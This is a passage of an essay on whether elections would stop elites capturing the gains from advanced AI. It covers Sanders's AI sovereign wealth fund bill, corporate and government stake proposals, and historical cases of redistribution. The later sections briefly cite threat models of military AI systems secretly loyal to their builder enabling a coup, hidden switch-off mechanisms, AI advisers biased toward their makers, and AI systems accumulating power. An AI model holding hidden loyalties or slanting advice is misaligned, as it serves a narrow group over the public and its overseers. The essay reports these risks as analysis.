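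Total American pay, including benefits, is roughly $16 trillion a year, so the payout would equal about 2% of it. If AI eliminated half of all pay, the fund would need about $160 trillion, 23 times its estimated starting size, to replace that income with a 5% payout. The fund might grow a great deal then, but at its starting size it would only supplement pay.

The money for payouts might not be available at first. The bill doesn't allow payouts to depend on selling the shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because companies pay the same dividend on every share, paying the public fund $350 billion a year would require them to pay private owners another $350 billion, for a total of $700 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet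 profitable.

He also said that the public would lose nothing if share prices crashed. The government would not have paid for the shares, so it could not lose an investment. But if the fund's value halved, the payment would fall to about $500 a person, which would matter to anyone who relied on it.

### Who would appoint the commission

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose as many company directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the members, subject to Senate confirmation, from four lists written by the Senate majority leader and three written by the Speaker of the House.

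The bill has several protections against capture. No more than four of the commission's members could belong to one party, and the president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the two years before joining, or take a job with one within five years of leaving. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

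These rules would make it hard for a company to sway a commissioner by promising them a job, but they do less to prevent influence over the people who choose the commissioners. The minority party writes none of the lists, though Sanders's office describes them as bipartisan. For five of the seven seats, the leader must consult a committee's senior members from both parties but need not follow their advice. A party that held the presidency and both chambers could fill four seats with its own members and the other three with sympathetic independents. AI companies could try to influence these choices with the kind of campaign spending they used in 2026.

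The commission also has wide discretion because its goals often conflict. It must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and a commission friendly to the industry could defend almost any vote by appealing to one of them. Because payouts would depend on company profits, voters might also come to oppose safety rules that reduced their yearly payment.

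Capture could also happen in Congress, which would decide each year whether to spend the 5% and on what. Alaska's legislature has cut the state's dividend in similar budget negotiations. A future Congress could give the money to favoured programmes or leave it in the fund without selling a share.

### Objections to the bill, and its chances

The American Action Forum, a conservative research group, argues that government directors would distort companies' incentives and slow innovation. This objection is stronger because the bill also taxes shares issued after the first levy. If a company issued ten shares to employees or new investors, it would have to issue ten more to the fund.

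Suppose a company is worth $200 million after the levy, half of it in private hands. It raises $20 million for a project by selling new shares, and must give the fund an equal number of shares. Private owners, old and new, still hold half the company. The project has to add $40 million in value for the old owners to break even, because half of whatever it adds belongs to the fund. The company could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, but young AI companies have few profits to reinvest. The levy is therefore not really a one-time tax, and Albrecht's warning about lost investment applies to it.

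The $200 million threshold would also give a growing company a reason to stay just below it. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies, but a single owner of half the industry might find it hard to avoid coordinating them.

Other critics doubt the comparison with existing public funds. Norway's fund owns no more than 10% of any public company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, which carried an AFP report. The Hoover Institution notes that Norway built its fund from oil revenue and Canada built its pension fund from workers' and employers' contributions, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. It is also unsure whether the plan is legally and politically feasible.

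The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative database, listed one sponsor and no later action. AFP gave it virtually no chance of passing. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but unless the bill passes before the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. President Donald Trump could also veto it.

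### Proposals from AI companies and the Trump administration

OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy. It would therefore depend less on a few companies than Sanders's fund would. OpenAI also warned in its paper that the gains could concentrate in a small number of companies like itself.

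In July, OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). OpenAI later sought a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $70 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $10. Sanders told AP that offers of this size might be a way to "buy off the public".

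Anthropic's proposals depend on how many people lose their jobs. Its June 2026 plan has separate measures for unemployment of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* raises basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity only for the unprecedented level, where the company says it is less certain about the right answers. Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's position by listing it as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic presented such funds among ideas it did not necessarily endorse.

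Trump has also spoken of making the public a partner in AI companies. His advisers disagreed about how to do it, according to TAG24. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Trump first proposed a national fund in February 2025, but Fortune (2026) found little progress by the end of July 2026.

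Instead, the administration has bought into companies one at a time. By December 2026 it held stakes in 41, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Mint put the total spending at about $30 billion (*See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*). Trump said in an interview that he might also take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he has reportedly considered one in Nvidia.

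These purchases give the public a financial interest, but no citizen receives a payment from them, and Congress did not approve the strategy. A president who can choose which companies the government invests in can reward allies and pressure others. The government also regulates these companies and buys from them, and owning shares gives it a reason to favour them over competitors. Trump personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. The government's portfolio is more exposed to capture than a fund with published rules and equal payouts would be.

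### Owning shares and controlling a company

A share usually gives its owner part of the company's profits and a vote for its directors. Companies can separate these rights, so the public could own much of an AI company without having any say in it. The American government owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on its board. A government can also have a say in a company while owning little of it, as with the single "golden share" that lets the American government veto some of U.S. Steel's decisions.

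Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows how far control of a company can be separated from a claim on its profits. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, about 5% of the company. According to Fortune's report on the company's October filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, so they have no direct claim on the profits. Through a separate company, the seven co-founders hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

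A fund that bought all the other shares would receive nearly all of Anthropic's profits but still lose any vote that the founders opposed. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their control. That control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it.

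This structure could protect the company's safety goals from shareholders who want faster profits. It also leaves major decisions about a powerful technology to a few unelected people. Giving citizens ordinary shares would spread the income without changing who makes those decisions.

Sanders's bill addresses the problem by taking half of every class of shares, whatever a company's own rules say. Anthropic would apparently have to issue a second special share to the government, leaving the founders' share with about 25% of the vote and the public fund with 50%. The fund could block any decision that needed a majority, but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. The effect on the trust is less clear, because the bill transfers shares, and the trust's power to choose directors might not come from a share.

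## Would votes still limit capture if AI did most of the work?

In the cases described so far, ordinary people had other support besides their votes. Employers needed their work, governments needed their taxes or military service, or an outside authority protected the ballot. Advanced AI could remove several of these supports at once, so the findings from Brazil or Sweden may not apply to an automated economy. The table compares the cases.

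| Case | What changed | Gain that people shared | What stayed captured or unshared | What stood behind the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New democracies after 1960 | Elections replaced dictatorships | Higher tax revenue, more schooling | Incomes did not reliably become more equal, least of all where few people owned the land | Labour and taxes, with varying state capacity |
| Britain and Sweden | Parliaments widened the vote in stages | Schools, pensions, welfare | Top incomes, lightly taxed until the First World War | Factory labour, threat of revolt and, in Britain, a mass army |
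| American South | Black men lost the vote; Black Southerners regained it in 1965 | State money and higher relative wages after 1965 | Cheap labour and low school taxes before 1965 | Federal enforcement, workers' ability to leave |
| Brazil | Voting machines made more poor people's ballots count | Health care for poor mothers | No detectable change in income inequality | Labour, a state able to count votes and run clinics |
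| Chile | A secret ballot freed tenants' votes | Lower land prices, later land reform | Employers' power to dismiss; the army ended elections in 1973 | Rural and urban labour, an official ballot |
| Villages in India, Indonesia and Sierra Leone | Elections, audits, participation rules | Jobs, roads, primary schools | Cheap labour in Maharashtra, stolen road money in Java | State laws, outside auditors, farm labour |
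| Norway and Alaska | Oil money reached existing democracies | Public funds and, in Alaska, a dividend | Alaska cut the dividend instead of taxing incomes | Capable institutions, Norwegian taxpayers, American federal law |
| Rich democracies today | Incomes before tax became less equal | Taxes and transfers protected most middle classes | Business groups' influence on American policy | Labour, taxes, older welfare programmes |
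| American votes of 2026 | Voters decided on taxes on the rich | Higher taxes on top incomes in three states | Californian billionaires' unsold shares | Courts and officials who carry out the result |

The last column is partly a judgement, because researchers rarely measured how much each support contributed. Brazil comes closest to isolating the effect of the vote, because health spending shifted in poor people's favour even though employers needed their work no more than before. The vote therefore added to the leverage poor people already had, but none of these cases shows what votes achieve for people who have no other leverage.

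### The argument from lost leverage

The argument that past findings would not carry over to an automated economy has three premises:

1. Votes limited elite capture because elites also needed ordinary people or feared them.
2. Advanced AI would end that need and that fear, because machines could replace soldiers, police and officials as well as workers.
3. Without need or fear, the legal right to vote would not protect people. Elites would abolish elections, or elections would stop deciding much.

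Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that governments serve people partly because of elections and partly because states need citizens to pay taxes, fill offices, obey most laws voluntarily, and staff the police and army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks falling. If AI did all these jobs, people might still vote but lose influence over the real decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that AI systems themselves, and not only their owners, could end up with much of the power.

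*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on human rulers and owners. A government that taxes workers gains from schools and clinics, because healthy, educated people pay more tax. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies gains more from power stations and data centres. Drago and Laine still think democracy is probably necessary for a good outcome.

In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) argue that the main danger is a feedback loop between inequality and weak democracy. As pay falls, the rich gain influence and everyone else grows discontented, which weakens democracy. Governments then do less to reduce inequality, so it grows further. They think governments can interrupt the loop, for example by strengthening unions, publicly funding election campaigns and ending tax rules that favour machines over workers.

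Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is less pessimistic about rich countries. Politicians who ignore displaced workers can lose office, so elections tend to correct the damage unless the shock is too abrupt or large, or AI's owners have captured the politicians. He worries more about poorer countries, which have less money to compensate people and often have weaker institutions.

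Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that she does not expect countries like the United States to take away the vote. She imagines elections in which biased AI systems help parties choose candidates who suit the technology companies, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. In her scenario, a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in, and people accept this because they are getting richer. Such a society could redistribute a great deal and still be captured. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, similarly warn that concentrated wealth and power could leave only a façade of democracy.

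Advanced AI would also give owners a stronger reason to weaken elections. In the five-person example, a fair vote on taxes costs the richest person 23.45. If AI did all the work and the richest person owned all the AI, that person would earn the whole 50 and the other four would earn nothing. The median voter would then have no earnings to lose and would want a tax rate of 100%. After waste, everyone would receive 5. The owner would lose 45, so controlling the result would be worth almost twice as much to them as before. Influence could also become cheaper if AI can tailor a lobbying campaign to each legislator.

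### Did votes work because elites needed people?

Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that governments reward people for their economic usefulness. Most do no paid work, few could fight, and no government fears that they will revolt, yet rich democracies pay them a great deal. *What should the government prioritise when tackling its welfare trilemma*, by the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, reports that pensioner poverty has halved since 1997, when three in ten British pensioners were poor, and that older people are now half as likely as children to be poor. Since 2010, increases in the state pension have added £900 a year to older households' incomes, while working-age families on benefits have lost £1,500.

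Votes are a likely reason. Vlandas, in *Aging advanced capitalist democracies*, argues that older voters care more than others about pensions and punish governments less for slow growth, so governments protect pension budgets over spending that would do more for the economy. Sanderson and Scherbov, in *A Near Electoral Majority of Pensioners*, cite a study of 21 democracies in which social spending was higher where over-65s made up more of the population, even after accounting for the governing party's ideology. This is weaker evidence of political influence than it sounds, because a country with more pensioners spends more in total even if each gets the same pension.

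Disabled people who can't work also receive public support, although they are too few to win elections alone. The usual reply is that workers have reasons to support both pensioners and disabled people, since they expect to grow old, know that they might fall ill, and would often have to support their parents if the state did not. Workers' leverage may therefore protect all three groups, and they would all lose that protection at once if AI did most of the work.

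This reply fits evidence from Sweden, where elected councils spent more on unemployed workers but no more on people who depended permanently on poor relief. But people on permanent relief couldn't vote at the time, which may explain the difference instead. Pensioners today show that a group can win large transfers without leverage of its own, though not that a whole population could.

Elites' dependence on workers can also hurt those workers. Landowners in the American South and in Maharashtra used their political power to keep labour cheap because they depended on it. An elite that relied on machines instead would not have this motive, although it would still want to avoid taxes.

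British factory owners needed workers long before those workers could vote. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, argues that the kind of labour they needed mattered. Early factories employed unskilled people at low wages. Labour's share of British national income fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845, and both the old elites and the new industrialists opposed giving everyone the vote. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. Wages rose, incomes became more equal, and the rich had less to fear from elections. If Boix is right, advanced AI threatens democracy largely by making incomes less equal, and early redistribution could reduce the threat.

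Fear of revolt may have mattered less than the premise assumes. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracy spread, von Knebel (2026) doubts that it was the driving force, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Gun ownership is a poor test of the British and Swedish reforms, where the threat came from crowds and strikes. Von Knebel gives more weight to economic development, mass armies and the value of educated workers. But advanced AI could make mass armies and educated workers unnecessary too, so democracy could still be vulnerable under this explanation.

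### Whether people would lose their leverage without a fight

The second premise requires robots and weapons as well as software, and workers still have leverage in the meantime. Dorrell points out in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment, and Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI after nearly five months on strike.

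More people may resist as they see advanced AI approaching. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for describing a society that slides into disaster without serious opposition. These scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, organised resistance or a change in public attitudes. He suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

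Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of revolt supports him. In the earlier example, a poor worker earns 5 a year and would have 6 after a revolt or 7 with the vote. Suppose a revolt is possible this year, but automated policing will make one impossible from next year on. A one-time payment of 2 this year would give her the equivalent of only about 5.2 a year. She would rather revolt, so the elite has to offer something lasting. People who already have the vote could use their remaining leverage in the same way, to demand permanent shares in AI companies or a constitutional right to an income.

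Kulveit and colleagues address the objection that people would notice and resist. They argue that companies that profit from automation will use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, making resistance harder each year. The AI industry's spending on the 2026 elections is a small example, although the money went to both sides of the debate over regulation.

Automated armies are the most dangerous part of this scenario. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. A coup normally needs many people to take part and many others to stand aside. If military AI systems obeyed one official, or were secretly loyal to the company that built them, a small group could seize power without persuading anyone.

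Military AI systems could still refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can, if developers trained them to follow the law and outsiders checked them for hidden loyalties. But Hadshar points out that a well-meaning company might build in a hidden way to switch its systems off if a government tried to seize power with them. An audit that removed all secret loyalties would also remove this safeguard.

Boix (2021) counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship, none of them in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. But all the rich democracies in that record needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so we can't tell whether wealth alone protected them. Von Knebel cites more recent and less encouraging figures, which show that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study that found only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once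 such a decline has begun.

### How far AI resembles oil

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of the argument, because their governments already need little from most citizens. Like oil, advanced AI takes a lot of capital to develop, is likely to be controlled by a few companies and governments, and could bring in revenue with very few workers.

Most governments are still far from that position. *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil at about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Company taxes supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up about 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. If half of American pay disappeared and tax rates stayed the same, the government would lose about a third of its revenue and would have to tax capital to keep running. Its budget would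 then begin to look like an oil state's.

Norway shows that voters can keep control of oil revenue. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), an economics paper, warns that democracy may become unstable if workers own little capital, and gives Norway's public fund as a counterexample. But Norway had a strong democracy and honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. That finding is encouraging for established democracies, although Norway never depended on oil as completely as a country might depend on AI.

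Where people have no effective vote, their welfare depends heavily on what the ruler fears. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births to 9. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed rulers in Oman and elsewhere to build welfare states. Such a threat can therefore protect people even when the government does not need them. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove that protection as well.

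AI could be worse than oil for ordinary people in other ways. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. It also has some reason to educate people for other work because it expects its oil to run out, whereas AI does not run out and keeps improving.

Some people expect companies' need for customers to protect the public. The investor Marc Andreessen has pointed out that Tesla wants to sell its cars to as many people as possible, which suggests that AI companies will want to spread their products widely too. *AI risk and the resource curse*, an open letter, counters that Tesla sells few cars to people with no income. If many people had no income, companies might sell mainly to one another, to governments and to people who own capital.

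Oil fields can't move abroad, but it is unclear whether AI can. Boix (2021) expected AI know-how to move easily between countries. He argued that this could help democracy survive because owners who can move their wealth have less to fear from voters. The same mobility would also limit what voters could take. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that AI's computing needs have instead increased investment in fixed assets, and that this has given the industry a greater interest in capturing its regulators. A data centre is easier to tax than software, so its owner has more reason to influence whoever sets the tax.

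### Whether elections could hold on their own

If people had no leverage left, elections could still limit the elite when its members disagreed with one another or when officials and machines continued to carry out election results.

AI's owners are divided. According to 80,000 Hours, most powerful people have reason to prevent extreme concentration of power because they would lose out if a rival won. But divided elites may share power mainly with each other, as Britain's landowners and industrialists did in 1832.

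Hadshar suggests that AI systems might eventually enforce agreements permanently, which would allow a few governments or companies to divide the world's resources under an agreement that never ends. The same technology could also help the public. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites extended the vote because nobody believed their promises of future payments. If an AI system could enforce such a promise, a guaranteed income might protect people even after their votes no longer had influence. Hadshar says it is unclear whether such enforcement will be possible.

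AI could also make it easier for people to organise. Hadshar accepts that majorities with good AI tools might become more powerful than they have ever been. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, is sceptical, because people who organise also need something to withhold. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too poor and scattered to act together, while people after AI would be in constant contact but have nothing to withhold. Boix (2021) finds little evidence that digital tools have helped opposition movements democratise dictatorships.

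Borretti's objection is more convincing for dictatorships than for working democracies. In a democracy, a majority wins by turning out and agreeing on what it wants, and doesn't need to withhold anything. That is enough as long as somebody enforces the result, as the federal government eventually did in the American South. A country has no higher government to protect its voters, so its courts, its legislature and the design of its AI systems would have to protect them.

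Using AI to make oversight easier looks more promising than using it to make protest easier. Audits reduced theft in Indonesian villages, but they were rare, and villagers had little to gain from checking the accounts themselves. An AI program could check every account in every village, but its usefulness would depend on who controls it. 80,000 Hours warns that people may come to depend on AI advisers that favour the companies behind them. Biased advice would leave voters less informed, and therefore easier to sway with campaign money, even if every vote counted.

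### Failures that do not depend on leverage

Even if the argument from lost leverage is wrong, votes might fail to spread the gains from AI, most obviously across borders. People outside the countries that host AI companies can't vote there. The fund in Sanders's bill would pay each American about $1,000 a year. The same money split among everyone in the world would pay each person around $43 a year. None of the cases in the table involved voters sharing large gains with people outside their electorate.

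The gap between countries could grow quickly. Suppose one country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by 25% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would produce about 70% of world output after ten years and 94% after twenty. A fair vote in that country could divide its income equally among its citizens, but most of the world's people would live elsewhere and share the remaining 6%.

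Other countries would also lose bargaining power. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026) applies the argument about workers to nations. If one country can produce nearly everything more cheaply, it gains less from trade and has less reason to respect international rules. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain* reports a warning by the writer Carvalho that a country dependent on a few foreign AI providers could be hurt without force. Boix (2021) expects factories to move back to rich countries once cheap labour no longer matters, and thinks migration might become the main way out of poverty for people in poor countries. But voters in rich countries would decide whether to admit them.

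Much might also change between elections. Forecasts of growth from advanced AI run as high as 20–30% a year, according to Dorrell. At 25%, an economy would grow to 2.4 times its size in the four years between American presidential elections. In an earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago predicted that the outcome would be settled within one to five years after AI that outperforms people at most work becomes widely available.

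Democracies have usually responded much more slowly than that. Tax revenue rose for about 15 years after countries became democratic, and Norway made the first deposit in its oil fund 27 years after its first large oil discovery. Voters could use retroactive taxes to recover gains made between elections, but Californians have just banned most state taxes of that kind.

The gains from AI may also be larger than any in the data. Boix (2023) reports that the American economy grew by about 2.5% a year in the twentieth century and western Europe's by almost 3%. Replacing most people's pay would mean redistributing roughly half of national income. Democratisation after 1960 typically raised taxes by only 2 or 3% of GDP, so estimates of its effect can't show whether voters would secure redistribution on that scale.

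However, very fast growth might make redistribution easier. If the economy became ten times larger, a 5% tax paid out equally would give each person half of today's average income. Boix (2021) cites research suggesting that inequality does less harm to democracy in highly developed countries, perhaps because very rich people barely notice a higher tax. An elite might therefore allow everyone a comfortable life while keeping nearly all of the gains and deciding how to use them.

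Finally, voters may want something other than redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines why people with material reasons to support redistribution often vote for right-wing populists instead, and looks for part of the answer in what work gives people besides pay. Someone who loses a job that gave them status and purpose may prefer a politician who promises to bring it back over one who offers a dividend.

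### Which past findings carry over

Findings that depended on ordinary people's usefulness would be the least likely to hold if AI did most of the work. Britain taxed the rich heavily when it needed a mass army, and Southern counties provided some schooling for Black children because their parents might otherwise have left. Neither reason would apply if machines did the fighting and the farm work. It is harder to tell whether the results for countries that democratised after 1960 would hold, because people there gained votes while they still had leverage, and the estimates can't separate the effects of the two.

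Evidence about how elections work should carry over better. A country with advanced AI could still have confusing ballots, as Brazil did, or voters who fear being watched, as in Chile. Surveillance could make the secret ballot even more valuable, since people who depend on a public payment might fear losing it if officials could learn how they voted.

The theory that elites use their wealth to regain the power they lose in elections would also apply if AI did most of the work, because it depends on how much they stand to lose. They have more to lose as income becomes more concentrated. Organising opposition to a few very rich people would remain difficult, unless AI tools made it easier.

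Norway's history suggests that the order of events may matter most. Outgoing dictators used constitutions to protect their wealth while they still held power, and workers could do the same before they lose their leverage. They would need to choose carefully what to protect. Alaska's constitution, for example, protects the state's oil fund but not the dividend it pays residents.

Taxes and payments that adjust automatically should also help if AI did most of the work, since they helped protect the middle class in most rich democracies and do not have to wait for an election. Suppose the five people in the example already have a 70% tax and equal payments when AI takes over all the work. The median voter's pay falls from 3 to nothing, and the richest person's income rises from 40 to 50. With the tax and payments still in place, the median voter's income after both falls only from 5.45 to 4.55.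 Without them, she would have nothing. This protection lasts only if every later budget follows the rule, and Alaska's budgets stopped following its dividend formula.
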